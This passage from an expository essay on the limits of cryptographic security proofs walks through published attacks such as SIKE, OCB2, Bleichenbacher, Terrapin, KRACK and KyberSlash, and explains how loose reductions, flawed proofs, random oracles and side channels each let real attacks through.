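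The general lattice isomorphism problem may still be hard. Straznickas and Weis identify other number systems in which their operation τ does not exist, and *Beyond LWE* (2026) notes that the attack exploits the algebraic structure of HAWK's lattices. HAWK's designers had added this structure to make the scheme fast and compact. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, Léo Ducas, one of the designers, concedes that they "went one step too far" compared with the standardised methods.

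### SIKE and Rainbow

Two candidates in NIST's earlier post-quantum competition failed in a similar way in 2022. One was SIKE, a method for agreeing on a secret key. Its security relied on the difficulty of finding an isogeny, a certain kind of map between two elliptic curves. But to make the key exchange work, each party also had to publish where its secret map sent certain points. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed how to recover the map from this extra information, and broke the smallest proposed version in about an hour on one processor core. Their attack does not solve the general problem of finding isogenies, which does not provide this extra information.

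Rainbow was a signature scheme based on systems of quadratic equations in many variables. It added a second layer to an older scheme, UOV, to make keys and signatures smaller. Ward Beullens found an attack on the layered structure that recovers a key for the smallest version in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. The attack did not break UOV, which is on NIST's third-round list of May 2026 along with the related schemes MAYO, QR-UOV and SNOVA.

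In all three cases, the scheme depended on a special version of a problem, with extra structure or extra published data that made the scheme more efficient. Years of failed attacks on the general problem were weak evidence that the special version was hard. Readers of a security proof should therefore check exactly which problem it relies on.

In 2019 Google and Cloudflare also tested SIKE on live connections between Chrome and Cloudflare's servers, using the same parameter size that Castryck and Decru later broke. The test combined SIKE with X25519, a conventional key exchange, so that an eavesdropper would have to break both. Recordings of those connections are therefore still protected against anyone without a large quantum computer. Combining two key exchanges this way takes some extra bandwidth and computing time, but that seems worthwhile because it can keep a connection secure when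 one hardness assumption turns out to be false.

### How much security a reduction loses

Even if the assumption holds, the proof may guarantee very little, because the guarantee for the scheme is often weaker than the assumption about the hard problem. Concrete security is the practice of quantifying this loss. If breaking the hard problem takes 2^a work, and the reduction turns an attack into a solution only once in 2^b attempts, the theorem guarantees that an attack on the scheme takes at least 2^(a−b) work. Cryptographers call the reduction tight if b is close to zero and loose if b is large.

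RSA signatures are the usual example. The signer publishes a large number N, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent e. Anyone can easily raise a number to the power e and keep the remainder after division by N, but only someone who knows the primes can easily reverse this by taking an e-th root. In the full-domain-hash version, the signer applies a public hash function H to the message m, which gives a number between 0 and N − 1. The signature is the e-th root of H(m).

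Bellare and Rogaway proved this scheme secure in the 1990s, treating H as a random function that the attacker has to query. Their reduction receives a number y and has to find its e-th root with the help of a forger. It cannot compute roots, so for each message m the forger asks to hash, except one chosen at random, it picks a random s and sets H(m) = s^e, which makes s a valid signature on m. For the remaining message, it sets H(m) = y. If the forger happens to forge a signature on this message, the signature is the e-th root of y.

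The reduction must guess in advance which message the forger will choose. If the forger makes 2^60 hash queries, the guess is right about once in 2^60 attempts. If breaking RSA takes 2^112 work, which is NIST's estimate for a 2048-bit N, the theorem guarantees only that forging takes at least 2^112/2^60 = 2^52 work.

This figure slightly understates the security, since a forger who makes 2^60 queries has already done 2^60 work. The bound guarantees more work when the forger makes fewer queries, and the guaranteed work equals the work of making the queries at 2^56. But DES also has 2^56 possible keys, and a purpose-built machine searched through them within days in 1998.

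Jean-Sébastien Coron improved the reduction in 2000 by setting many traps instead of one. For each message, his reduction tosses a biased coin. With probability p it sets H(m) = s^e and can sign the message. Otherwise it sets H(m) = y·s^e and cannot sign, but a forgery on that message, divided by s, gives the root of y. To succeed, the reduction must be able to sign all q_s messages whose signatures the forger requests, and the forgery must fall on a trap. The probability of this is

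> p^(q_s) × (1 − p),

which is largest when p = q_s/(q_s + 1), where it is about 1/(2.7 q_s). The number of hash queries has disappeared from the loss. This matters because attackers can compute as many hashes as their hardware allows, but they must get signatures from the signer. With 2^30 signatures, about a billion, the loss is roughly 2^30 and the guarantee rises to 2^82. (The factor of 2.7 costs another bit and a half, which the usual figure ignores.) A million machines performing a billion operations per second each would need about 150 years for 2^82 operations.

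Coron's paper changed the proof but not the signature scheme, so at least 30 of the missing 60 bits were never a weakness of the scheme.

### Should anyone worry about the gap?

The cautious response is to choose keys large enough to cover the loss. Bellare and Rogaway's reduction guarantees that forging a signature takes 2^112 work only if breaking RSA takes 2^172. NIST rates a 3072-bit modulus at 2^128 and a 7680-bit modulus at 2^192, so the signer would need a size between these, and signing would become many times slower. In practice, people usually choose RSA key sizes based on the best known factoring attack and ignore the loss.

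For full-domain-hash signatures, the gap between the proven bound and the best known attack is probably harmless. Nobody knows a way to exploit it, and the best known attack is still to factor N. A 2003 modification of the scheme by Jonathan Katz and Nan Wang also suggests that the gap comes from the proof technique. In their version, the signer adds one random bit to each message before hashing it, and uses the same bit if the message comes up again. The reduction can then prepare two hash values for every message, one that it can sign and one for which a forgery would solve the underlying hard problem. The forger cannot tell them apart and picks the second half the time, so the loss is only a factor of 2. If the theorems measured real security, one extra bit would make forgery about 2^29 times harder, and it is hard to imagine an attack for which that would be true.

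In 2012, Saqib Kakvi and Eike Kiltz found another way to close the gap. They gave a tight proof for the original scheme when the exponent e is small, but it relies on a stronger assumption than the hardness of RSA. An engineer must choose between a weak bound from a well-tested assumption and a strong bound from one that fewer people have attacked.

Sometimes, though, the gap is real. Sanjit Chatterjee, Alfred Menezes and Palash Sarkar give an example in *Another Look at Tightness* (2011). A message authentication code is a short tag that a sender computes from a message and a secret key, so that a receiver with the same key can detect tampering. Suppose that each key has 80 bits and that forging a tag for one particular user takes about 2^80 work. Real attackers often don't care which of N users they break. The standard reduction for this case picks a user at random and succeeds only if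 the attacker forges a tag for that user, so it loses a factor of N.

The attacker can gain exactly that factor. The attacker obtains the tag that every user produces for one fixed message and stores the tags in a table, then tries keys, computing the message's tag under each and looking it up in the table. Each trial tests the keys of all N users at once, so a match should turn up after about 2^80/N trials. With a million users (about 2^20), the attack takes about 2^60 trials instead of 2^80. Checking the matching key on a second message is enough to rule out an accidental match. Designers can prevent the attack by using longer keys, or by mixing a value unique to each user into every tag so that one trial no longer tests everyone's key.

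A loose reduction is therefore a reason to look for an attack at the step where the proof loses its factor. For RSA signatures, the loss comes from guessing which message the attacker will forge a signature on, and nobody has found an attack there in two decades of looking. For authentication codes, it comes from guessing which user the attacker will target, and a simple attack does exist. Engineers who deploy one key per user across millions of users should assume that security is weaker by the full factor.

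### Sweet32 and the end of the bound

For older ciphers, the proof and the attack gave almost the same limit on how much data could be encrypted safely, but people exceeded it anyway. Triple DES and Blowfish encrypt 64-bit blocks, so the collision bound no longer guarantees security after about 2^32 blocks, or 34 gigabytes. Bellare and colleagues proved a bound of this form in 1997 for CBC, the mode in which web connections used triple DES. Many engineers regarded the limit as theoretical. In 2016, some web servers still accepted triple DES, and Blowfish was the default in OpenVPN, a popular program for private network connections.

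In CBC mode, the sender XORs each message block with the previous ciphertext block and then encrypts the result. If two ciphertext blocks under the same key are equal, the inputs to the cipher were equal too. An eavesdropper who sees this collision can XOR the two preceding ciphertext blocks to get the XOR of the two message blocks. If the eavesdropper already knows one of those message blocks, this reveals the other.

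Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent turned this into a working attack, called Sweet32, in 2016. Their target was the cookie that a browser sends with every request to prove that its user has logged in. A malicious web page made the victim's browser repeatedly send the same kind of request, so the attacker knew most of each request and only the cookie was secret. They calculated that an eavesdropper would need about 785 gigabytes of traffic to recover a 16-byte cookie. This is much more than 34 gigabytes because most collisions are useless. The formula predicts around 300 collisions in 785 gigabytes, nearly all of them between two blocks that the attacker already knows. Their experiment took less traffic than expected, recovering the cookie from 610 gigabytes after 30.5 hours.

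The attack would have worked equally well against a perfect cipher with 64-bit blocks, because it didn't rely on any weakness in triple DES itself. The remedy was to change the key more often or use larger blocks. In 2017 NIST lowered the limit for triple DES from 2^32 blocks under one key to 2^20, which is about 8 megabytes. At that limit the chance of any collision is 2^40/2^65, or about one in 33 million. NIST has disallowed new encryption with triple DES since the end of 2023.

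## What if the proof is wrong or relies on an ideal component?

The proof for triple DES was correct, but people encrypted more data than it covered. Other proofs have failed because they contained a mistake or relied on a component that nobody can build. A careful reader can find both kinds of failure on paper, but this has sometimes taken more than a decade.

### OCB2

Authenticated encryption hides a message and adds a tag that lets the receiver detect tampering. OCB is a family of methods that do both with a block cipher, using little more computation than encryption alone. Phillip Rogaway published the second version, OCB2, in 2004, with a proof that an attacker must either break the cipher or process about 2^(n/2) blocks of n bits, which for AES means roughly 300 exabytes under one key. ISO, the international standards body, adopted OCB2 in 2009. Minematsu and Inoue (2018), in *An Analysis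 of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption*, list years of outside work on the OCB family. The attacks in that work either needed about as much data as the bound allows or assumed misuse, such as encrypting twice with the same nonce (a value meant to be used only once).

In late 2018, Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu forged an OCB2 message with one encryption request, one decryption request and a few XORs. Their forgery always succeeds, whichever block cipher OCB2 uses.

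OCB2 derives a secret mask from the key and the nonce for each position in the message, so that equal blocks encrypt differently. It then uses the cipher E with a mask Δ in two ways:

> XEX: Δ XOR E(Δ XOR x)
>
> XE: E(Δ XOR x)

Every message block except the last goes through XEX. The last block and the tag use XE, which saves an XOR. Rogaway proved that mixing the two is safe under certain conditions, including that the same mask is never used with both. He used this result to prove OCB2 secure, but only briefly addressed whether OCB2 meets those conditions.

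It does not. Position 1 holds an ordinary block in a two-block message, but the last block in a one-block message. An attacker can therefore have the sender encrypt two blocks, and then send the receiver a one-block ciphertext with the same nonce. Let A and B be the masks for positions 1 and 2, and let ℓ be the public code for the length of a full block. The tag of a one-block message is E applied to the message XOR a third mask, which happens to equal A XOR B. The forgery takes four steps:

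1. The attacker requests an encryption of the two blocks ℓ and m, where m can be anything. The ciphertext blocks are c_1 = A XOR E(A XOR ℓ) and c_2 = m XOR E(B XOR ℓ).
2. The attacker submits the single block c_1 XOR ℓ, with m XOR c_2 as its tag. This tag equals E(B XOR ℓ).
3. The receiver treats the block as a last block, computes E(A XOR ℓ), and XORs it off. What remains is the message A XOR ℓ.
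4. The receiver computes the expected tag, E(A XOR B XOR A XOR ℓ). The two A's cancel and leave E(B XOR ℓ), so the receiver accepts.

The forged message is gibberish, but an attacker who sees it learns A and can use it to compute the value of E on the nonce. Minematsu and Inoue show how the attacker can use further requests to learn the value of E on other inputs and then compute a valid tag for any chosen message. Two weeks after they announced the forgery, Bertram Poettering published an attack on OCB2's confidentiality. Three days later, *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2* (Iwata, 2018) showed how to decrypt messages in full.

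*Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) combines the three reports. The attacks do not work on OCB1 or OCB3, and someone who only eavesdrops still cannot read OCB2 messages. The paper also repairs the scheme by using XEX for the last block, which adds one XOR per message and makes the proof valid, but the repaired version cannot exchange messages with the old one. ISO told users to stop using OCB2 and began removing it from the standard. Patent claims had kept OCB2 out of most open-source libraries, so most of the affected systems were probably commercial products, which outsiders cannot easily identify.

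### Other mistaken proofs

A mistake in a proof does not always lead to an attack. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Rogaway proposed OAEP, a way to add randomness to a message before encrypting it with RSA. The sender appends a row of zeros to the message m, picks a random r, and computes

> s = (m followed by zeros) XOR G(r)
>
> t = r XOR H(s)

where G and H are public hash functions. The sender then applies RSA to s and t together. The receiver reverses these steps and rejects the message if the zeros are missing. Cryptographers believed that Bellare and Rogaway had proved this secure even against attackers who can request decryptions of other ciphertexts, and not only with RSA but with any function of its general type (easy to compute, but hard to reverse without a secret). The reasoning was that nobody could produce a valid ciphertext without already knowing the message inside, so decryption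 requests would be useless.

The gap, which Victor Shoup found in 2001, is that an attacker can start from somebody else's ciphertext. Suppose the function leaves s readable and lets anyone XOR a chosen string into the hidden t. The attacker flips some bits of m inside s, works out how H(s) changes, and adjusts t to compensate. Because r is unchanged, the zeros are too, and the receiver decrypts an altered version of a message the attacker has never seen. Shoup did not know of a real function with these properties, but the theorem's assumption did not exclude one.

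RSA does not leave s readable. In the same year, Eiichiro Fujisaki, Tatsuaki Okamoto, David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern showed that anyone who can recover s can reverse RSA completely, which restored the theorem for RSA. Their reduction has to run the attacker twice, so an attacker who succeeds with probability ε yields an RSA solver that succeeds with probability of only about ε². But nobody had to change any software. (James Manger's attack on OAEP implementations, also from 2001, exploits error messages and has nothing to do with this gap.)

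In other cases, correcting the proof weakens the security bound. In 2012, Tetsu Iwata, Keisuke Ohashi and Minematsu found an error in the proof for GCM, the authenticated encryption method that protects much of today's web traffic. Their corrected bound was worse by a factor of about 2^22 for nonces of unusual length. Later work recovered most of the loss.

Language models have begun to find such errors too. The abstract of CryptanalysisBench, reprinted in Bruce Schneier's post *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), reports that a model found a previously unknown error in the published security proof of KINDI, a lattice-based scheme that NIST dropped after the first round of its post-quantum competition. The proof was meant to show that KINDI is secure against attackers who can request decryptions.

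### Random oracles

The proofs for OAEP and for RSA signatures also both treat the hash function as ideal. They use the random oracle model, which Bellare and Rogaway set out in 1993. The model replaces a real hash function such as SHA-256, which is a short public program, with a box that everyone can query, including the attacker. The box answers each new input with a fresh random string and gives the same answer if the input comes up again, so nobody can learn anything about an output without querying the box for it.

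Reductions in the random oracle model often choose the hash values themselves, as those for RSA signatures do. Nobody can do this with SHA-256, whose outputs are already fixed. A proof in this model therefore covers only attackers who feed the hash function inputs and read its outputs, not attackers who make use of its code.

In 1998 Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi showed that this can determine whether a scheme is secure. Their example adds a rule to any secure signature scheme. Before signing a message, the signer runs it as a computer program, with the message itself as input. If the result equals the hash of the message, the signer publishes the secret key.

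With a random oracle the rule is harmless, because nobody can write a program that predicts a random 256-bit answer, except by luck with probability 2^-256. With SHA-256, the attacker asks for a signature on the code of SHA-256. The program's output then equals the hash by definition, and the signer hands over the key. A better hash function would not help, since the attacker could submit its code instead. So the scheme is provably secure in the random oracle model and insecure with every real hash function. (The full construction needs an extra step to limit how long the signer may have to run the program.)

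The usual reply is that no sensible designer would build a signer that runs messages as programs. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes took this side in a 2015 retrospective, arguing that there was no evidence that a proof's need for a random oracle indicates a real weakness in the protocol. They also gave examples of protocols that were redesigned to avoid random oracles and had weaknesses the originals lacked. For decades, every scheme known to fail when a real hash function replaced the random oracle had been built to fail, which supported their view.

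### False statements with valid proofs

That changed in January 2025, when Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked a standard protocol that lets one computer convince others that it ran a program correctly, without their having to run it themselves. Some blockchains use protocols of this kind to process thousands of transactions elsewhere and record only a short proof of the result. Someone who could prove false statements on such a blockchain might be able to steal money.

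In an interactive proof, the prover first commits to some claims, and the verifier then asks a random question about them. A cheating prover who could predict the question could prepare for it. In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed replacing the verifier's question with a hash of everything the prover has sent so far, so that the prover can write the whole proof alone. If the hash function is a random oracle, the prover still can't predict the question before committing.

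The attack is easiest to follow for a program with two outputs, y_0 and y_1, which are numbers modulo a large prime:

1. The prover commits to a secret input w by publishing a short digest of it, and claims that the program outputs 0 and 0 on w.
2. The verifier checks both outputs at once by drawing the straight line that has height y_0 at position 0 and y_1 at position 1. Its height at position r is (1 − r)y_0 + r·y_1. If the true outputs are not both zero, the line crosses zero at no more than one position, so a random r almost certainly exposes the lie. The rest of the protocol checks that the prover has given the true height at r.
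3. Under Fiat and Shamir's method, r is the hash of the digest and the claimed outputs.
4. The attacker writes a program that takes w, computes its digest, computes r from the digest in the same way as the verifier, and outputs y_0 = r and y_1 = r − 1.

These outputs differ by one, so they are never both zero and the claim is false for every w. But the height at r is (1 − r)r + r(r − 1) = 0, which is the value the verifier expects, so the attacker can complete the rest of the proof honestly.

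The attack works for any hash function, because the attacker can include the function's code in the program. The security proof for the random oracle model remains correct, because no program can contain the code of a truly random function. The trick is the same as in 1998, but this time the protocol was already designed to run programs that other people supply.

Khovratovich and colleagues also showed that, given any program and any false output, they can write a second program that behaves identically on every input, yet for which they can prove the false output. An auditor who runs the second program will see only correct results.

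### Is this still contrived?

Cryptographers disagree about how much this matters. Matthew Green, in *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025), calls ideal models "bogus" and warns that they can create confidence in schemes that are totally insecure in practice. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds the result exciting as theory but expects no practical attacks from it. He calls the new cases only slightly less weird than the old ones and "still highly contrived".

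Schneier's view seems right for most uses of Fiat and Shamir's idea. Many digital signatures rely on it, but they don't run a program chosen by the attacker, so the attack doesn't work on them. The attack also fails if the proof system accepts only programs too simple to compute the system's own hash function.

For general-purpose proof systems, the old reply is much weaker. The protocol is standard and only the program is contrived, so if strangers can submit programs, one of them can submit a contrived one. Honest programs also contain the suspicious ingredient, a computation of the system's hash function, because engineers often want to prove that they have checked other proofs. Designers pick hash functions that make this computation efficient. Anyone who runs such a system should treat the program as a possible attack and have someone read its code.

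### Why mistakes last, and what attackers add

The OCB2 error survived for fourteen years in a well-known scheme by one of the field's leading authors. One reason is that the faulty step looked routine, and Rogaway's definition of forgery may also have helped hide it. In his game, the attacker makes encryption requests and then submits a forgery, and the referee decides outside the game whether the forgery is valid. Minematsu and Inoue point out that the proof needs the decryption to happen inside the game, and decryption is the step where the receiver reuses a mask in the wrong form.

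Later researchers also tended to build on the theorem instead of checking it. In 2013 two of them published a proof that OCB2 was secure under an even weaker assumption about the cipher, and the forgery contradicts that result too. Even Inoue and Minematsu, who were rereading the original proof for educational purposes, first tried to fix the flaw they noticed because they were convinced the scheme was sound. They found the forgery only after several repairs had failed. Within a couple of years of the OCB2 proof, Bellare and Rogaway had warned that cryptography might be approaching "a crisis of rigor" because many proofs had become practically impossible to verify.

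Checking a proof and attacking a scheme work best together. When a proof has a gap, engineers still don't know whether to withdraw the scheme, as with OCB2, or wait for a better proof, as with OAEP. Trying to exploit the gap, starting from the failed step, can settle this. Inoue and Minematsu ran their forgery against OCB2's reference code, so people could reject the proof without having to trust another long argument. The forgery needs only two requests and no knowledge of the cipher, so a systematic search through short sequences of requests might have found it at any time after 2004.

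Computer-checked proofs would catch some of these errors. A proof checker would not have accepted the OCB2 argument without proof that the two forms never share a mask. But a checker would accept a correct random-oracle proof for a system that Khovratovich and colleagues can attack. Ordinary tests would also miss this weakness, because the system behaves properly on programs not designed to abuse it. To find the weakness, a tester has to write a hostile program that contains the system's own hash function.

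## What can a real attacker do that the model leaves out?

Real systems often give attackers more information than the security game allows. A server's error messages may reveal why it rejected a message, or it may take longer to reject some messages than others. Attackers have exploited such leaks even when the proof was correct.

### What an error message reveals

Few servers decrypt altered ciphertexts and return the results, but many report whether decryption worked, and in 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that this can be enough. Web servers at the time used RSA with a format called PKCS #1 v1.5. The number m that the sender encrypts starts with the bytes 0 and 2, followed by random padding and the actual secret. If the decrypted number had the wrong format, many servers sent an error message. An attacker who has intercepted the ciphertext c = m^e can use this as follows:

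1. The attacker picks a number s and sends the server c·s^e. This decrypts to m·s modulo N, because (m·s)^e = m^e·s^e.
2. The server usually reports an error. But between one in 256 and one in 65,536 numbers start with the right two bytes, depending on N, so after enough attempts the server accepts one.
3. The attacker now knows that m·s starts with 0 and 2, which rules out nearly all possible values of m.
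4. Further choices of s narrow the range until only one value of m remains.

For a 1024-bit N, this takes about a million requests. Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon had already covered such an attacker in a 1991 security definition, which describes a game where the attacker may request decryptions after seeing the target ciphertext. Nobody had proved PKCS #1 v1.5 secure in that game.

The next version of the standard added OAEP, whose repaired proof covers this game. In 2001 James Manger attacked OAEP through error messages too. An OAEP message starts with a zero byte, and the decryption procedure checks this byte before it checks the rest. If the server's errors reveal which check failed, an attacker can recover a message with little more than a thousand requests. The game gives the same answer to every rejected ciphertext, so the theorem does not cover this attacker. Sending the same error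 message for both failures is not enough, because one may arrive sooner and so reveal which check failed.

### The encrypted length in SSH

Administrators use the SSH protocol to log in to remote computers. SSH sends data in packets, each of which starts with a 32-bit number giving the packet's length and ends with an authentication tag. The original design encrypts the length as well as the data, so that eavesdroppers cannot see where packets begin and end.

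In 2002 Mihir Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre showed that the standard version of SSH was theoretically insecure. They proposed several small changes and proved the resulting variants secure, even against attackers who can submit altered ciphertexts. In their model, the attacker submits a complete ciphertext and gets back either a message or a single error symbol. But a real server must decrypt the length field before it can tell whether a ciphertext is complete.

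In 2009 Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, showed how to exploit this. Their target was CBC mode, which SSH used by default. Suppose the attacker wants to read the message block p behind a ciphertext block c. If a is the ciphertext block before c, and D stands for decrypting one block, then p = a XOR D(c). The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker waits for a quiet moment and sends c to the server as the first block of a new packet. The server XORs D(c) with the last block it received, z, and gets p' = z XOR D(c).
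2. It follows that p = p' XOR z XOR a. The attacker has seen both z and a on the network, so every bit of p' that leaks reveals the corresponding bit of p.
3. The server reads the first 32 bits of p' as the length of the new packet and waits for that much data.
4. The attacker sends random blocks, one at a time. When the server has enough data, it checks the tag, finds it wrong, and ends the connection. The amount of data sent up to that point reveals the length, and with it 32 bits of p.

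Against a server that accepts any length, this attack always works, but the attacker must send about 2^27 blocks on average, or two gigabytes. OpenSSH and its derivatives made up over 80% of SSH implementations. OpenSSH was harder to attack because it checked the length first. If the length was below 5 or above 2^18 bytes, the server sent an error message and disconnected. If it passed that check but did not fit a whole number of blocks, the server disconnected without an error message. If it passed both checks, the server waited for more data.

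The attacker can tell these reactions apart. A random length passes the first check with probability 2^-14 (one in 16,384), and the attacker then knows that the first 14 bits of p' are zero. Somebody who guessed 14 bits of p would be right as often, but would not know when. The length passes both checks with probability 2^-18 (one in 262,144), and the attacker can then learn all 32 bits by sending at most about 2^14 more blocks. Removing the length checks would make the attack succeed every time.

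Each attempt ends the connection, so to get more than one small chance, the attacker needs a program that keeps reconnecting and a secret, such as a password, that appears at the same place in many connections. Albrecht and colleagues calculate that an attacker who picks the right moments then needs at most 2^14 + 2^4 connections, or 16,400, to recover 32 bits. They first tested the attack on a server modified so that the first check passed about one time in four, and reliably recovered 32 bits. Against the unmodified server they recovered 14 bits several times, but did not see the 32-bit attack succeed in the time they had.

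The default mode was not one of those proven secure in 2002. One mode that was proven secure starts each packet from a fresh random block. The attack also applies to that mode if engineers add it to OpenSSH in the obvious way. It works better there, because the attacker can choose the starting block instead of waiting for a suitable one. Counter mode, also proposed in 2002, resists the attack.

### The repairs

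OpenSSH's first change was to send the same error message for both failed length checks. This stopped the 14-bit attack but not the 32-bit one, which depends on how long the server waits. Version 5.2 also made the server keep accepting data after a failed length check until it had 2^18 bytes, and only then check the tag and disconnect.

This patch created a new side channel. Paterson explains in *Secure Channels* that a server computed one tag, over 2^18 bytes, if it received a bad length. If the length was acceptable, it computed two, the first when the packet seemed complete and the second at 2^18 bytes. The extra computation covered about 2^17 bytes on average, which takes long enough to measure, and an attacker could use the time difference to recover up to 30 bits of a block. Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues published the timing attack in 2016 in *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* and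 estimated that about 20,000 servers were exposed to it. They also found 130,980 OpenSSH servers still vulnerable to the original attack, seven years after its publication.

Theorists extended the model more quickly. In *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, Paterson and Watson (2010) let the attacker deliver a ciphertext byte by byte and included OpenSSH's length checks and the different errors they cause. They proved that SSH's counter mode is secure in this model, assuming that the block cipher is. In 2012, researchers turned the idea into a general framework for encryption whose ciphertexts arrive in fragments. The 2016 paper used this framework to prove the security of the modes that OpenSSH had added in the meantime.

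### Terrapin

Those proofs left out the counters that SSH uses to detect missing messages. Each side counts the messages it has sent and received, and the sender includes the message's number when computing its tag. If an attacker deletes message 5, the receiver will check message 6 as though it were number 5, and the tag won't match.

Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk (2023), in *Terrapin Attack*, found a way to delete messages without causing this error. The counters start at zero when the connection opens, so they also count the unencrypted messages of the handshake, in which the two sides agree on a key. The server signs part of the handshake, but the signature does not cover optional messages. One of these is called IGNORE, and the standard requires every receiver to accept it and do nothing. An attacker who controls the network between client and server can proceed as follows:

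1. During the handshake, the attacker sends the client an IGNORE message. The client's count of received messages is now one too high.
2. Encryption starts. The server sends its first encrypted message as number 3, while the client expects number 4. The attacker deletes this message.
3. The server sends its second encrypted message as number 4. The tag is correct, and neither side notices that anything is missing.

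The attacker can delete more messages by inserting more IGNOREs. The first encrypted message is often a list of optional features, and deleting it can switch off a defence that OpenSSH had just introduced against eavesdroppers who time a user's keystrokes. The consequences were worse for AsyncSSH, a Python implementation with bugs of its own. An attacker with an account on the same server could log the victim into the attacker's account and read everything the victim typed.

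The 2016 proofs assume that both counters are zero when encryption starts. Readers could hardly have noticed, because the paper leaves out the relevant pseudocode. Bäumer and colleagues found the assumption in a co-author's doctoral thesis and in the 2002 model. Albrecht and Paterson, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, concede in *Analysing Cryptography in the Wild* that their simplification was "both false and significant".

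Whether the attack works depends on the encryption mode. It always succeeds against ChaCha20-Poly1305, provided the attacker guesses the length of the deleted message, which is usually easy. Against a newer form of CBC, it succeeded in 0.03% to 84% of trials, depending on the software. OpenSSH had added both modes after the 2009 attack. In a scan of 15 million servers in October 2023, 71.6% supported a vulnerable mode. The older counter mode that Paterson and Watson analysed is not affected. In that mode, deleting a message causes the two sides to XOR the next message with different masks, so it decrypts to nonsense and its tag fails.

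The fix, called strict key exchange, makes the protocol match the proof by resetting the counters to zero when encryption starts. It also requires both sides to disconnect if an unnecessary message arrives during the handshake. By February 2024, 28 of the 33 vendors the researchers contacted had released patches.

Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) tested those patches in *Finding SSH Strict Key Exchange Violations by State Learning*, using a program that sends a server many different sequences of messages and reconstructs the server's rules from its replies. The program used 94 kinds of message, whereas earlier studies of SSH had used at most 21 and left out the optional ones. Seven of ten implementations broke the new rules, usually by accepting messages they should have rejected, and two of the seven had critical vulnerabilities. In the SSH server that comes with the Erlang programming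 language, anyone who could reach the server over the network could run code on it without logging in. No proof about SSH's encryption would have revealed this, because the attacker doesn't need to break the encryption.

### KRACK

Wi-Fi had a similar problem with a counter. WPA2, the standard that protects most wireless networks, starts each connection with a handshake of four messages. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues published a proof that this handshake gives the device and the access point a shared key that nobody else knows. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker can read traffic without learning the key.

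The device installs the key when it receives the third message, and confirms by sending the fourth. If the fourth message is lost, the access point resends the third, and the device reinstalls the same key and resets its packet counter. An attacker positioned between the device and the access point can cause this by blocking the fourth message.

WPA2 XORs each packet's data with a mask computed from the key and the counter. After the counter resets, the device reuses earlier masks. This is the same failure as a repeated r in the scheme (r, F_k(r) XOR m). The failure was worse on some Android devices, whose software erased the key from memory after the first installation and so installed an all-zero key the second time.

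Everything He and colleagues had proved remained true, because their theorem covers who knows the key, but not when a device installs it or what happens to the counter. Windows and iOS were not vulnerable to this version of the attack because they ignored the repeated third message, which the standard required them to accept.

### Time and radiation

Most security games also treat decryption as a single step that takes no time. In 2024 NIST standardised ML-KEM (previously known as Kyber), a method for agreeing on keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. In 2025 Daniel J. Bernstein and colleagues published KyberSlash, a pair of timing attacks on several of its implementations, including the official reference code.

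To decrypt, the receiver has to turn numbers between 0 and 3328 into bits, and the reference code did this by dividing by 3329. The numbers depend on the secret key, and some processors take longer to divide larger numbers, so an attacker can learn about the key by sending specially constructed ciphertexts and timing the receiver's responses. On a Raspberry Pi 2 and a small embedded processor, researchers recovered secret keys in minutes to a few hours. Programmers fixed the problem by replacing the division with a multiplication and a shift, which take the same time for every input.

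Timing attacks on cryptographic software had been known since Paul Kocher published the first ones in 1996, and careful programmers had long avoided code whose branches or memory addresses depend on a secret. But the usual tools for finding such code did not flag divisions, so this leak was easy to miss.

Certification can also miss such leaks. In 2024 Thomas Roche extracted signing keys from YubiKey 5 security tokens by measuring the electromagnetic radiation of their Infineon chips. The duration of one step in computing a signature depended on a one-time secret. The attacker has to open the token and use expensive equipment, so the attack is impractical against most people. But the flaw was 14 years old, and the affected chips had passed about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of Common Criteria, a certification scheme in which laboratories try to attack the product.

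### Do the models catch up?

Practice-oriented cryptographers have a reply to all this. Each attack shows them what their models lack, they add it, and the designs that follow come with proofs that cover it. For the reply to reassure users, the model should sometimes get there before the attackers do. In the cases above, it seldom did:

| Attack | What it exploited | What existed beforehand | What followed |
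|---|---|---|---|
| Bleichenbacher, 1998 | Errors for a wrong format | A suitable game, from 1991 | A move to OAEP |
| Manger, 2001 | Different errors for different failures | A game with only one kind of failure | A warning to implementers in the standard |
| SSH, 2009 | Ciphertexts that arrive in pieces | Models of piecewise delivery, but without errors | A wider model in 2010 |
| KRACK, 2017 | Reinstalled keys | A proof about who knows the key | A wider model in 2020 |
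| Terrapin, 2023 | Counters altered before encryption starts | A 2015 warning about another protocol | A protocol changed to fit the model |
| KyberSlash, 2025 | The time a division takes | Known timing attacks and rules for avoiding them | New tools that flag divisions |

Bleichenbacher's attack was the only one fully covered by a game theorists already had, and the designers of the format had not used that game. For KyberSlash, the general danger was well known. In the other four cases, the attack came before a model that covered it. It took seven years for someone to find what each of the SSH proofs of 2002 and 2016 had left out, and twelve years for the WPA2 proof. After the attacks became public, theorists needed only one year to produce a model that included the 2009 attack on SSH, and three years for the 2017 attack on WPA2.

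This count is biased against proofs, because an attack that a proof prevents never becomes famous. In 2015, for example, Cédric Fournet, who worked on a verified implementation of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, pointed out an attack much like Terrapin on a draft of TLS 1.3. The designers changed the draft before release. SSH had no such help, and slides from the internet standards body IETF describe the proofs about it as retrospective. This objection to the count therefore seems fair for protocols that theorists examine while the design can still change, and much weaker for those they analyse only after millions of people are using them.

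SSH's counter mode also partly supports the reply. Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre proposed it in 2002 with their proof, and it resisted both the 2009 attack and Terrapin. However, their model covered neither attack, so some of that resistance was luck.

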